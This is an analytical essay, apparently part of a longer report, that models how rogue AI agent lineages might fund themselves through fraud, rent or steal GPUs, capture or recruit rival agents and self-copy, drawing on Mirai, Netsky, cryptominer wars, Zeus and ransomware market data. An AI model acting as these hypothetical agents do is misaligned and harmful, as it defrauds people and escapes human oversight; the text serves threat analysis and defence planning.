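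The FBI's results indicate how strong this effect can be. In 2024 it began contacting people who were being defrauded by cryptocurrency investment schemes. HSToday reports that it has reached more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 for each person contacted. The saving per person is large, but the total is small beside the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud in a single year. Total losses still rose by 26%, so defenders have not yet kept up with the growth in fraud.

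The price of compute could also change. In the middle case, rogue agents would rent about 66,000 GPUs, or 1.3% of the assumed stock. That seems too few to move the price much in a normal market, but a modest increase in demand can raise prices noticeably when supply is as tight as it has been in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes high prices and almost no availability in early 2026. In Sarı's index, the median price of the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the group that includes the A100 and H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 and the oldest group became cheaper. If agents had to pay $2.40 an hour instead of $1.60, their capacity in the middle case would fall from 66,000 GPUs to 44,000.

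Rogue agents that rent GPUs would bid mainly against companies, not each other. A lineage that earns $2 per GPU-hour from fraud can't rent the GPU if an honest business will pay $3 for it. Growth in the ordinary AI industry therefore limits rogue agents that rent, even if nobody detects them. It doesn't protect against theft, because higher prices make stolen GPUs more valuable and a larger industry has more GPUs to steal.

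Human help can also become scarce. Fraud often needs someone to open a bank account or collect a payment, and some agents may rely on human accomplices for this. In Lo and Zhao's model, a growing AI population divides a limited supply of human help among more instances, so each gets less. The same would happen to rogue agents that shared a small number of willing helpers, and more GPUs or victims would not increase the number of agents those helpers could support.

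The strongest reason to expect larger pools is that existing fraud figures reflect the cost of human labour. A criminal who must pay a person to write messages for six weeks will look for victims with savings. At $1.60 or 40 cents an hour, an agent can afford to spend a day on someone who will lose $50, and it can do so in languages that few professional fraudsters speak. Those losses hardly appear in the FBI's totals because causing them has seldom been profitable. Lower running costs therefore raise K in two ways, because each dollar supports more instances and more dollars are within reach. Agents might also find income that doesn't exist yet, such as selling services to other agents.

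At first, only the lineage that finds a new source of income profits from it. How long that lasts depends on how easily rivals can copy the method, and methods that consist of text are very easy to copy. The discoverer then has a reason to stop rivals from reaching the same victims or machines. The capacity formula does not account for this incentive.

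## Malware that removes rival malware from the same machines

Malware authors have acted on this incentive for more than twenty years. A weakness that lets one program into a computer usually lets others in too, and some authors have written code that deletes any malware already there. This is the longest record of self-spreading software competing for real machines. Because people wrote and directed all of this malware, the record is weak evidence about what AI agents would choose to do, but it is better evidence about what happens once programs start removing each other.

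Malware that removes rivals from the machines it infects need not become the only kind on the internet. Dozens of kinds could persist, each keeping rivals off nearly every machine it holds.

### Netsky against MyDoom and Bagle

Worms are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. In mid-February 2004 a new email worm, Netsky, began deleting known versions of an older one, MyDoom, from the computers it reached. According to the security company Kaspersky, it later also deleted a third worm, Bagle. The people who wrote MyDoom and Bagle retaliated, and Kaspersky's *Virus-Writers Declare War On Each Other* (2004) reports that five new versions of the three worms appeared within three hours on 3 March.

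Netsky could delete only the versions of rival worms that its author knew about, and it did little to keep the next one off the same computer. The worms arrived mainly as email attachments, and a user who had opened one could open another.

The contest did not visibly reduce the total amount of malware across the internet. Kaspersky estimates that the most prolific versions of these worms produced 80–90% of malicious traffic in March and April. eWeek's *Beating the Bagle, Netsky Plague* (2004) cites MessageLabs, an email-filtering company, which found one version of Netsky in one in 19 emails at the peak.

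In the security company Sophos's figures for 2004, five versions of Netsky accounted for 41.6% of virus reports, while the leading versions of MyDoom and Bagle accounted for 2.4% and 1.6%. These are shares of reports, not of infected computers, and Netsky may have led because it spread better by email rather than because it deleted its rivals. German police arrested Netsky's author, Sven Jaschan, then 18, in May 2004, but techpartner.news reports that one of his Netsky versions still topped Sophos's chart two years later.

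Some infections made a computer easier for the next worm to enter. MyDoom left behind a program that accepted files from outside, and another worm, Doomjuice, used it to spread to computers MyDoom had infected.

### Mirai and its copies

The best measurements come from home devices. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, broke into routers, cameras and video recorders that still had factory passwords. It joined them into a botnet, a network of infected devices under one operator's command, which flooded websites with traffic. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports nearly 65,000 infections in 20 hours, a peak of 600,000 in late November 2016 and about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

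Someone published Mirai's source code that autumn, and other operators soon built their own versions. Dale Drew, then chief security officer of the network company Level 3, describes a "turf war" over the devices Mirai targeted in IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*. Another program, Hajime, competed for the same devices.

After infecting a device, Mirai closed the login service through which it had entered and stopped other programs from reopening it. Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting the device removed it and made the device vulnerable again.

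In *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Griffioen (2022) measured how well variants of the Mirai malware kept rivals off the devices they infected. For six weeks in early 2018, 7,500 decoy devices recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 infected devices. Griffioen identified 39 variants from these attempts and used a flaw in Mirai's random number generator to work out when each infection had begun. The variants usually kept rivals out, but 8.9% of infected devices carried more than one variant at some point. Some devices had a second way to log in, which Mirai's original code left open.

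A few operators had fixed this oversight, and their variants are useful for comparison. The device counts can overlap because control of some devices passed from one operator to another during the study.

| Variant | Devices infected | Share of all devices | Devices shared with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIORI | 75,249 | 37% | 5,680 |
| JOSHO | 23,487 | 12% | 3,726 |
| MASUTA | 5,338 | 3% | none |
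| SORA | 4,631 | 2% | none |

MASUTA and SORA shared no devices with rivals. At the average rate, each would have shared more than 400, so this is unlikely to be luck. But both held very few devices, while MIORI held the most despite sharing thousands. The original Mirai came second, with 62,235 devices. Four variants are too few to establish a rule, but in this sample the variants that kept all rivals off their devices did not become dominant.

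The count also depends on whether competitors are defined by their code or by who operates it. Of all the addresses trying to break into devices in this way, 87% were running code derived from Mirai. In terms of code, that is close to a selective sweep, in which one variant spreads until nearly the whole population descends from it. But dozens of rival operators were running that code, and they locked each other out of devices despite its shared origin.

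Operators competed mostly for devices that had already been infected, which accounted for 88.5% of new infections. They gained an average of 27,182 devices a day and lost 26,757. After a restart, a device stayed clean for 33 hours on average. When the same variant returned, it took only 1.5 hours, perhaps because operators kept lists of working passwords. Larger botnets also tended to capture freed devices sooner. Both advantages favour established operators, as in the Lotka-Volterra case where the starting numbers determine the winner.

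Other factors also left room for competing malware. AKUMA had passwords that no other variant used, including one for a router popular in Japan. MASUTA added a single password for an old video recorder and grew from 810 to 3,455 devices in one day, mostly in Vietnam. Compatibility also mattered, because some of the malware was probably crashing the devices it infected. On one network, devices with MIORI restarted after an average of 106 minutes and devices with MASUTA after 32, while Hajime's infections lasted nine times as long as the network's average.

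Infected devices searched for new victims, but in most variants a central server run by the operators installed the malware. Griffioen concludes in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* that the variants would die out without this continuous help. The thesis also gives a reproduction number of 1.0033, meaning that each infection led to about one more. That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because any stable population replaces itself one for one. The reliance on servers is better evidence, and it limits the comparison with rogue agents, which by definition have no operator to restart them.

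Even so, the Mirai family has lasted. Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, still count Mirai variants among the dominant families in data through May 2020. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that attackers still widely exploit factory passwords nearly ten years after Mirai's source code appeared.

### Miners on cloud servers

Operators of cryptocurrency-mining malware have a stronger reason to remove rivals. Two botnets can share a camera with little loss to either, but mining uses all the processor time available. If two equally demanding miners share a server, each gets about half the processor time, so deleting one roughly doubles the income of the other's operator.

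Intezer's *War on the Cloud* (2019) describes how Pacha, a criminal group active since September 2018, broke into Linux servers and disabled other cryptocurrency miners there. One of its main rivals was a group named Rocke. A memo from CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity team, *Hacking groups compete for cryptojacking cloud-based infrastructure* (2019), adds that both groups were trying to capture as many cloud machines as possible and that one of them killed any other mining malware it found.

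So most servers probably ran only one miner at a time. Across all the servers, neither group quickly eliminated the other. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the contest lasted nearly two years, and *Rocke Group Actively Targeting the Cloud* (Fishbein, 2021) reports new Rocke malware in April 2021. This evidence is weaker than the Mirai study because it doesn't show what share of the servers each group held. Rocke could have lost most of its servers and still have been active.

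The groups also borrowed from each other. Unit 42 reports that Rocke began with a copy of another group's code, and that a group called TeamTNT copied a rival's method for removing a cloud provider's security software. Another group, WatchDog, may have disguised its operations as TeamTNT's.

The malicious agent that Fadilpašić described in October 2026 recruits other AI agents already on a machine into its cryptomining operation instead of deleting them. This works because agents can take new instructions, whereas an ordinary miner is of little use to a competitor.

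### When the stronger virus takes everything

*Winner Takes All* (Prakash, Beutel and colleagues, 2012) proves that if each machine can hold only one virus and conditions are uniform, only one virus survives, even though different viruses could occupy different machines. This makes the Mirai figures harder to explain than they first appear.

In their model, a machine is clean, carries virus 1 or carries virus 2, but never carries both. An infected machine passes its virus to each clean neighbour at rate β and loses it at rate δ. When all N machines can reach each other, the equations are

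dI₁/dt = β₁(N − I₁ − I₂)I₁ − δ₁I₁

dI₂/dt = β₂(N − I₁ − I₂)I₂ − δ₂I₂

I₁ and I₂ are the numbers of machines with each virus, and the term in brackets is the number of clean machines. The strength of a virus, σ = βN/δ, is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect before losing the virus, if all the others were clean. On other networks, λ replaces N. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are connected, and it measures how easily things spread. If virus 1 has a strength above 1 and is stronger than virus 2, virus 2 dies out. The proof covers any connected network, though for networks in general it approximates random infections by their averages.

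In an example with 1,000 machines, two viruses have strengths of 6 and 4, the number of machines each infected machine would infect before losing the virus if all the others were clean. Virus 1 can grow until only 167 machines (1,000/6) are clean, when each infected machine infects just one other. Virus 2 reaches that point at 250 clean machines (1,000/4). Once fewer than 250 are clean, virus 2 shrinks while virus 1 keeps growing, until virus 1 has 833 machines and virus 2 has none. On its own, virus 2 would have held 750.

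Tilman's rule applies here too, with clean machines as the scarce resource. Because no machine can carry both viruses, each infection leaves one fewer clean machine for either virus to infect. This corresponds to the Lotka-Volterra model with both competition coefficients equal to 1 and capacities of 833 and 750. The result is competitive exclusion, in which one virus eliminates the other from the whole population.

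The theorem requires what Prakash and colleagues call fair play, which means that every machine responds to a given virus in the same way. They suggest three reasons why real rivals coexist, and Mirai's variants fit at least two of them. Machines differ in how they respond, as they did to the variants with passwords for particular devices. Parts of a network may be only weakly linked. And when rivals are nearly equal in strength, one takes a long time to displace the other.

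The last reason is easy to underestimate. Suppose infections last 12 hours on average, as they did on the routers in Griffioen's study. Once virus 1 has spread to its maximum of 833 machines, a rival of strength 4 loses half its remaining machines about once a day, while a rival of strength 5.9 takes about three weeks to lose half. Many Mirai variants had nearly the same code, so slow exclusion could easily look like coexistence in a six-week study. By then one of the operators might have added a password and changed the strengths.

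Dropping the assumption of uniform conditions can also change the outcome. *Competing Epidemics on Graphs* (2021) studies viruses that spread over different sets of links, as two worms would if they used different weaknesses. Both can persist for some combinations of strengths, but not if every machine has the same number of links in both networks. *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (Ye and Johansson, 2021) shows how to find networks of any finite size on which either virus can win, depending on how many machines each starts with. On those networks an early lead would decide the winner, rather than only delaying the result as it does under fair play.

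### How much sharing lets both survive

Mirai's locks didn't always keep rival malware out, but the full-immunity model assumes that an infected machine can't catch a second virus. Alex Beutel, Prakash and colleagues allowed for partial immunity in *Interacting viruses in networks* (2012). Their model has a fourth state, in which a machine carries both viruses, and an interaction factor, ε. A machine that already carries one virus catches the other at ε times the normal rate, so ε = 0 means full immunity and ε = 1 means none.

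Prakash (2012), in *Understanding and Managing Propagation on Large Networks*, sets out the proof for a network in which every machine can reach every other. If virus 1 is the stronger and the two strengths add up to more than 2, both viruses can survive when

ε > (σ₁ − σ₂) / (σ₂(σ₁ − 1))

For strengths of 6 and 4, the threshold is 2/20, or 0.1, so the weaker virus can persist if infected machines are more than a tenth as easy to enter as clean ones. For strengths of 6 and 5, the threshold is only 0.04, so a lock that stops 95% of entries would not eliminate the rival. Viruses that barely spread are less able to coexist, and for strengths of 1.2 and 1.1 the threshold is about 0.45.

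Prakash's simulations of 1,000 machines with strengths of 6 and 4 match the formula. At ε = 0.4 both viruses survive, and the equations predict that virus 1 infects 72% of machines and virus 2 infects 51%. If machines lose both viruses at the same rate, about a third of machines carry both and 91% carry at least one. Under full immunity, only the stronger virus would survive, and it would infect 83%. Weaker exclusion therefore leaves more machines infected, just as milder rivalry allowed a larger total in the Lotka-Volterra examples.

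ε measures how easily a second infection takes hold, so the 8.9% of devices that carried two Mirai variants is not an estimate of it. ε was probably near 0 on most devices and may have been near 1 on those with a second way in. Even a small average ε is enough for rivals of similar strength to persist, so the devices with a second way in could have helped preserve the variety that Griffioen found.

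The factor can also exceed 1, as it did for Doomjuice, which depended on MyDoom's earlier infections. By the formula, a virus of strength 0.5 would die out alone but can survive alongside one of strength 3 if an infected machine is more than 2.5 times as easy to enter as a clean one. Removing the stronger virus would then make the weaker one die out too.

### What the owners gained

Some of these programs did protect the machines they infected from other malware. Jaschan first intended to write a "good" worm that would find and remove MyDoom and Bagle, according to DW's *Germany's World Class Computer Worms*. Netsky removed MyDoom, which had left infected computers open to other attackers, but it then used those computers to send the emails that were clogging inboxes.

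Mirai locked rival malware out of the cameras it infected, but this gave their owners little protection. Mirai still used the cameras to attack websites, and the lock lasted only until the next restart.

Hajime has a better claim to have protected the devices it infected. Its unknown author said, in a message left on those devices, that the program was securing them, and researchers found no attack function in it. Where its infections lasted much longer than its rivals', it presumably also kept attack botnets out for longer. Owners still had to trust a stranger who could have added an attack function at any time. BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, went further and permanently disabled vulnerable devices, so neither botnets nor the owners could use them.

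Mirai's operators could not permanently repair the weakness they exploited without losing access, because a restart removed the malware and they needed the weakness to get back in. Nearly nine in ten of their new infections were on devices that had been infected before. Operators whose malware survives restarts have more reason to close the weakness permanently, since they no longer need it. That would help device owners more than a temporary lock, but only after they had found and removed the malware that made the repair.

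The lasting protection in Griffioen's data seems to have come from owners securing their devices, which is how Griffioen explains why many were never infected again after a clean-up. Securing a device keeps out every variant, whereas a device that one botnet takes from another can still be used in attacks.

### How AI agents would differ

Mirai could run on a cheap camera, but a capable AI model may use so much of a data-centre GPU's memory that a second model cannot fit. Rival agents on these machines would be more like the miners than the Mirai variants, because they would lose too much by sharing. With ε near 0, a single winner is more likely under the theory among lineages that can use the same GPUs in the same ways.

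Agents might exclude rivals less strictly from machines without GPUs than from machines with them. Agents on machines without GPUs can do their reasoning elsewhere, as the Toronto-led virus did, so several lineages could share an office computer without slowing each other much, unless one chose to lock the others out.

A large model also spreads more slowly than Mirai did, because it takes longer to copy and fewer machines can run it. An agent that captures a new GPU server every ten days and keeps each for 15 days has a strength of about 1.5 when targets are plentiful. Rivals this weak need a leakier lock to coexist than fast-spreading worms do. At strengths of 1.5 and 1.3, the threshold for ε is about 0.31, three times the value for strengths of 6 and 4. Slow spreading also helps defenders, since finding each server in nine days instead of 15 would push the agent's strength below 1.

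The ability to choose new ways into machines favours variety. MASUTA quadrupled in a day because a person added one password. An agent that can find new weaknesses by itself could keep reaching machines that its rivals can't, and two lineages that spread through different weaknesses no longer compete under the fair-play conditions. But the same skill would help an agent enter a machine that a rival already holds, which Mirai's variants could seldom do before a restart. Once inside, it might also copy the rival's method, as Mirai's smaller operators copied passwords, mainly from larger botnets.

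An agent that captured a rival agent's machine would gain processor time, and might also find files containing the rival's earnings, login details for rented servers and notes on which methods work. Deleting the rival could destroy those files, whereas deleting a miner destroys nothing of value to the attacker. Taking over the rival agent or making a deal with it might therefore be more profitable.

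## Mergers and break-ups among fraud and ransomware groups

Online thieves have taken over rivals and made deals with them for years. Rogue agents would need some of the same sources of income, so this history is the closest evidence of how rivalry affects an illegal market.

### Two banking-fraud kits and a handover

Zeus was a kit for building botnets that steal from online bank accounts. Evgeniy Bogachev, a programmer known online as Slavik, created it in 2005 or 2006, and each criminal who bought it ran a separate botnet. By 2010 a newer kit, SpyEye, was taking customers from Zeus. SpyEye's author, Aleksandr Panin, promoted it as the "Zeus killer" because it removed Zeus from a computer before installing itself. Finextra's *Mother of all mergers* cites data from the security company RSA showing one new SpyEye server for every two new Zeus servers.

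The rivalry seemed to end in October 2010. Krebs on Security's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010) reproduces a forum message in which Panin announced that he had received the Zeus source code for free and would look after its customers. According to the message, Slavik had deleted his copy and given up the business. Panin offered Zeus customers 30% off SpyEye and promised to combine the two programs. Police in several countries were then pursuing people who had used Zeus to steal more than $70 million, which gave Slavik a reason to leave that had little to do with SpyEye.

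The deal made one person responsible for developing, selling and supporting both kits, but it didn't combine the botnets. Customers kept control of the computers they had infected and went on competing for bank accounts. The merger could still have raised the price they paid. Members of an exclusive forum urged Panin to charge more so that fewer hackers could afford the kit, and he acknowledged that he might double the price to several thousand dollars. A lasting monopoly might therefore have led to fewer thieves, each with a better tool.

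It's unclear how far the programs themselves merged, but a partial merger seems more likely than none. Krebs on Security described test versions with both programs' control panels in February 2011, three months before the full Zeus code leaked. The US Justice Department also alleged that Panin received the Zeus code and the right to sell it in November 2010, and built many Zeus components into SpyEye. However, Softpedia's *ZeuS and SpyEye Never Actually Merged* reports a later finding that Panin could simply have taken the parts he liked from Zeus once its code was public.

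Panin's control of the Zeus code lasted a few months at most. Someone was offering it for sale by February 2011, and Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) reports that the Danish security firm CSIS had found all of it on underground forums by 10 May. Krebs on Security (2016) names Panin's business partner, Hamza Bendelladj, as the suspected source of the leak. Prosecutors said the two men fell out after Bendelladj broke SpyEye's copy protection and let others have the program without paying Panin. Bendelladj also boasted of hacking a competitor and getting him arrested, a form of interference competition. Police arrested both partners in 2013.

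Slavik hadn't retired either, and several products followed within a year of the agreement that was supposed to leave only one. *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015) describes how a group that had worked closely with him since at least January 2009 continued with a private version of Zeus. In September 2011 that version became GameOver Zeus, which had about 200,000 infected computers at any one time and caused an estimated $100 million in losses before police took it down in 2014. Other programmers used the leaked Zeus code to build competing kits, including Citadel, Ice-IX and KINS.

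A programmer who hands over source code can keep a copy, and the recipient has no easy way to check. The same would be true of a rogue agent that promised to hand over its weights and shut down.

The leak made it easier to get into bank fraud, but it doesn't seem to have increased the amount of fraud. In *Why Them?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues analysed about 11,000 files of instructions that operators sent to Zeus-infected computers between 2009 and early 2013. The operators attacked an average of 601 web domains a month, and the monthly number stayed under the same ceiling after the leak. New botnets appeared at a rate of 48 a month before the leak and 33 after.

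The researchers suspect that something other than software was scarce, perhaps money mules, the people who receive stolen transfers and pass them on. One bank had acted on the same idea by letting a detected fraudulent transfer run until it had identified the mule, so the thieves lost a mule without getting the money. The number of domains does not measure losses, and thieves may have taken more from each bank. But if mules were the bottleneck, this is a real case of the capacity formula, in which the scarcest input sets the limit.

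### Ransomware from LockBit to Qilin

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and criminals demand money for the key. Most large groups also steal the files and threaten to publish them on a leak site. In *ransomware as a service*, a core group supplies the software, and outside criminals called affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the money. This has been the dominant arrangement since 2019, according to *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022). Qilin, the busiest group of late 2026, pays its affiliates at least 80% of each ransom, as Krebs on Security's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (2026) reports.

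LockBit led the ransomware market until early 2024, when an international police operation, Cronos, disrupted it through arrests and data seizures. Before then, it accounted for 20–30% of all victims named on leak sites, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Several other large groups, including RansomHub, closed or went quiet during 2025.

DragonForce then offered rivals a kind of merger. It presented itself as a cartel in which other groups could keep their own brands, and announced "coalitions" with LockBit and Qilin, according to Voice&Data's *India ranks among top 10 nations hit by ransomware in Q3 2025*. Check Point found little substance to these claims. One supposed member, Devman, had split from DragonForce in July 2025. A second was linked to a different group, ShinyHunters, and a third had named only about 20 victims. DragonForce itself was a real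 operation with 101 victims in the first quarter of 2026, but that was less than a third of Qilin's total.

Qilin gained the most from the closures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market* quotes Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos, who attributes Qilin's growth to experienced affiliates who came from the failing groups LockBit, RansomHub and ALPHV. Qilin's main challenger, The Gentlemen, began in the second half of 2025 and was close behind a year later.

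Check Point's counts show how the market changed. Some of the later counts come from @IT's *2026年上半期ランサムウェア動向まとめ アサヒを襲ったQilinが首位* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Each share for the largest group, except LockBit's, is calculated from the group's number of victims.

| Quarter | Active groups | Victims named | Share of ten largest | Share of largest |
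|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 51 | 977 | 68% | 20–30% (LockBit, before the police operation) |
| Q3 2025 | 85 | 1,592 | 56% | 14% (Qilin) |
| Q1 2026 | 71 | 2,122 | 71% | 16% (Qilin) |
| Q2 2026 | 93 | 2,139 | 58% | 13% (Qilin) |
| Q3 2026 | 117 | 2,830 | 49% | about 13% (Qilin) |

These numbers are rough because they rest on what criminals choose to publish. Victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks that groups claimed in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*. The ranking of the top groups is also uncertain. IntelFusions' *Qilin retakes the ransomware top spot from The Gentlemen* (2026) puts The Gentlemen first in July, while Check Point puts Qilin first that month. The Gentlemen publishes victims' names in large batches, including 41 on a single day, so its rank in a given month depends partly on when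 it posts them.

Groups also attack each other. In September 2026 someone using the name ShinyHunters broke into the leak site of the group Cl0p, claimed to have taken its source code, internal logs and private keys, and demanded money and a public apology. Researchers doubt whether the attackers were really ShinyHunters. The attackers tried to extort Cl0p instead of just knocking it offline, which fits the idea that capturing a competitor can be worth more than deleting it.

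### How concentrated the market is

The number of groups is a poor measure of concentration, since dozens of them may have only a few victims each. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one group's share as a fraction of the whole. A monopoly has an H of 1, and ten equal groups have an H of 0.1. If one of ten groups has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, H is 0.325. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal groups that would be just as concentrated, here about three.

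Check Point's report gives or implies the number of victims for each of the ten largest groups in the first quarter of 2026. Qilin had 338 of the 2,122 victims, a share of 0.159, which is 0.025 when squared. Akira had about 203, The Gentlemen 166, LockBit 163, and the other six between 80 and about 130 each. The squared shares of these ten groups add up to 0.062. The other 61 groups add between 0.001 and 0.01, depending on how the remaining victims were split among them. H was therefore about 0.065, equivalent to 15 groups of equal size.

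For the third quarter of 2025, CyberMaxx's *Ransomware Research Report Q3 2025 Audio Blog Interview* lists 230 attacks by Qilin, 155 by Akira, 125 by INC Ransom, 96 by Play and 60 by DragonForce, together almost 44% of the total. The squares of these five groups' shares add up to 0.046. Check Point puts the share of the ten largest groups at 56%. Using that figure to estimate the remaining groups' shares gives an H between 0.05 and 0.06, equivalent to about 18 groups of equal size.

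Concentration rose only modestly between these dates as measured by the Herfindahl index (H), although Check Point describes the change as a decisive return to consolidation. The gains went mostly to middle-sized groups, and Qilin's share hardly rose. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when H is above 0.18, and both quarters were well below that. The market was probably more concentrated before the LockBit operation, since a group with a 25% share adds 0.0625 to H by itself, nearly as much as all 71 groups together did in early 2026.

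Concentration was much higher in the early years, at least when measured by payments. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) examined 35 ransomware families and found that Locky received more than half of the payments and the top three families together received 86%. That gives an H of at least 0.31, equivalent to about three families of equal size. Today, payments may also be less evenly spread than victims, because a group that attacks large companies can earn more from fewer of them.

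### Why affiliates make leaders grow fast and fall fast

A core group that relies on affiliates can stay very small. @IT reports that Check Point analysed leaked chats and internal systems from The Gentlemen and found about nine operators, one of whom had used AI coding tools to build the group's control panel in roughly three days. The affiliates supply most of the labour and often bring access to victims' networks.

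This is why a new group can grow so quickly. The founder of The Gentlemen, who goes by Hastalamuerte, had worked as an affiliate for Embargo, LockBit, Medusa and Qilin. The new group started with access to about 14,700 firewall devices it had already broken into, and it went from no victims in August 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026. An established group can also grow quickly by taking in affiliates who leave a failing one. A group with 100 affiliates that recruits 5% more each month needs a little over eight months to reach 150, but it gets there at once if 50 experienced affiliates arrive from a rival that just collapsed.

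The same people can leave just as quickly. Hastalamuerte left Qilin over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The group that grew out of this dispute was Qilin's closest competitor a year later. LockBit relaunched in September 2025 and climbed to fourth place early in 2026, but it named fewer victims in each quarter after that and dropped out of the top ten. Researchers think many of its former affiliates had found other partners and saw no reason to return.

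Affiliates also make it harder to tell who is competing with whom. Computer Weekly's *Qilin crew continues to dominate ransomware ecosystem* describes research that linked several groups, including Qilin, through an affiliate who cashed out at the same cryptocurrency addresses. The groups are suppliers to this affiliate rather than rivals. A Herfindahl index of brands measures competition among those suppliers. It could differ considerably from an index of the people who break into networks, which nobody has the data to calculate.

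### Police as predators of the largest group

On a rocky shore in Washington State, the ecologist Robert Paine removed a species of starfish that ate mussels. The mussels then took over the space, and the number of species Paine was tracking fell from 15 to 8, as he reported in "Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity" (1966). The starfish had been protecting the weaker competitors by eating the strongest one. A predator that prefers whichever prey is most common can have a similar effect, even if no single species is always the strongest.

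Police might single out a criminal group that grows quickly. Lotem Finkelstein of Check Point told Infosecurity Magazine that law enforcement couldn't focus on any one group when the market was fragmented, but that a group growing as fast as Qilin should expect action.

The Lotka-Volterra example with capacities of 1,000 and 800 shows what this could mean for rogue agents. When the two lineages overlap completely, lineage 1 ends with 1,000 instances and lineage 2 with none. Now suppose that police go after each lineage in proportion to its size, and that this makes every instance count one and a half times against its own lineage's room to grow. The balance point is where

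1.5N₁ + N₂ = 1,000

N₁ + 1.5N₂ = 800

Both lineages now survive, with 560 instances of lineage 1 and 160 of lineage 2. The total of 720 is below 1,000, so enforcement has reduced the harm while preserving a competitor. If lineage 2 didn't exist, the same enforcement would hold lineage 1 to 667, so the competitor's survival offsets part of the reduction.

If police instead ignored lineage size and removed enough instances to lower both capacities by a third, lineage 1 would settle at 667 and lineage 2 would die out. Enforcement therefore preserves variety here because it targets large lineages.

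Some of the ransomware record fits this account. LockBit lost its lead after the police operation, and smaller groups grew. But affiliates switch groups readily, which could keep the market divided even if the police did nothing, so the effect of policing is hard to separate out. RansomHub disappeared without any police force announcing a takedown. Police are also slow to act against leading groups. Qilin led the rankings for more than a year without being disrupted as LockBit was.

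A larger problem with the starfish comparison is that a takedown usually removes a brand and leaves most of its affiliates free, whereas a starfish eats the mussel. Check Point describes a recurring pattern in which affiliates scatter after a police action and the surviving groups absorb them. In the equations, instances would move from lineage 1 to lineage 2 instead of disappearing, and the total would barely change.

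Police can also attack resources that all the groups need, such as hosting companies that ignore complaints. According to Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable*, the cryptocurrency-tracking company Chainalysis thinks sanctions and takedowns aimed at such shared services have raised criminals' costs. That would lower every group's capacity, and affiliates couldn't avoid it by changing brands. The bank that made thieves waste their money mules used the same approach.

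### Whether a divided market did less harm

The number of named victims nearly tripled between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, as the market broke up and the number of groups more than doubled. These figures don't show that fragmentation caused the rise. Victims also rose by about 50% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when the number of active groups fell, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups*. They rose by another third in the summer of 2026, when the number of groups was growing. Infosecurity Magazine suggests AI as a possible reason for the summer increase, and that July researchers identified what they believe is the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI.

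Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that between October 2025 and March 2026 new groups added victims without displacing the established groups. The Lotka-Volterra model predicts this when competitors overlap only partly. The Gentlemen is a plausible example. Only 13% of its victims in early 2026 were in the United States, compared with about half for ransomware as a whole, so it was attacking many organisations that Qilin might never have reached.

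Ransom payments fell as the number of victims rose. Chainalysis estimated payments at about $1.25 billion for 2023. TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* gives its later estimates as $892 million for 2024 and a little over $820 million for 2025. The steepest fall came in 2024, the year of the LockBit operation. TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds* reports 7,515 named victims and 124 groups for 2025. A 58% rise implies about 4,750 victims in 2024, so payments per named victim fell from about $188,000 that year to $109,000 in 2025.

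Ransomware groups mainly name victims who haven't paid, so when fewer victims pay, leak sites get longer even if the number of attacks stays the same. This explains only part of the increase. In 2025, 28% of victims paid. Even if half had paid in 2024, which is probably too high, the drop would have lengthened the lists by 44%, but they grew by 58%.

Fragmentation may have contributed to the fall in payments. A large group wants victims to believe that paying will get their files back, so it has a reason to make its decryption work. Small groups that expect to vanish in a few months have less reason to do so. One of them, Obscura, used software with a bug that permanently destroyed files larger than one gigabyte, whether or not the victim paid. Victims who hear of such cases have less reason to pay any group. If this explanation is right, fragmentation reduces what groups earn per attack,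 but some victims lose more because they can't recover their data even if they pay.

Better defences are probably the more important cause. Chainalysis cites improved incident response as one reason for the decline. According to Check Point figures reported by @IT, the share of victims who pay fell from 85% in 2019 to about 23%, and much of that fall may have come before the LockBit operation. Too few years have passed since then, and too much else has changed, to show that dividing the market reduced its income.

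### What copied agents would change

Ransomware groups are fragile largely because their members have separate interests. An affiliate who thinks Qilin owes him $48,000 can take his skills and stolen passwords elsewhere. AI instances that share goals would have no commission to argue about, and their lineage could keep the 80% or more of ransoms that Qilin pays its affiliates. A leading lineage might therefore hold a large share of the market for longer than LockBit did.

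Some lineages would be less united. An agent defined by a few text files might change sides if a rival could rewrite them. The malicious agent that recruits other agents into its mining operation shows that something like this is possible. Such agents would be more like affiliates, except that they might not choose to switch.

People also take a long time to build trust. The group behind GameOver Zeus grew to more than 50 people over several years. New members typically paid a fee and shared their profits, and they gained full access only gradually. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the ransomware group Conti, identifies the leaders who recruited, hired and trained staff as a weak point that police could target. An AI agent that needs another worker can copy itself instead of recruiting one, if it has the hardware.

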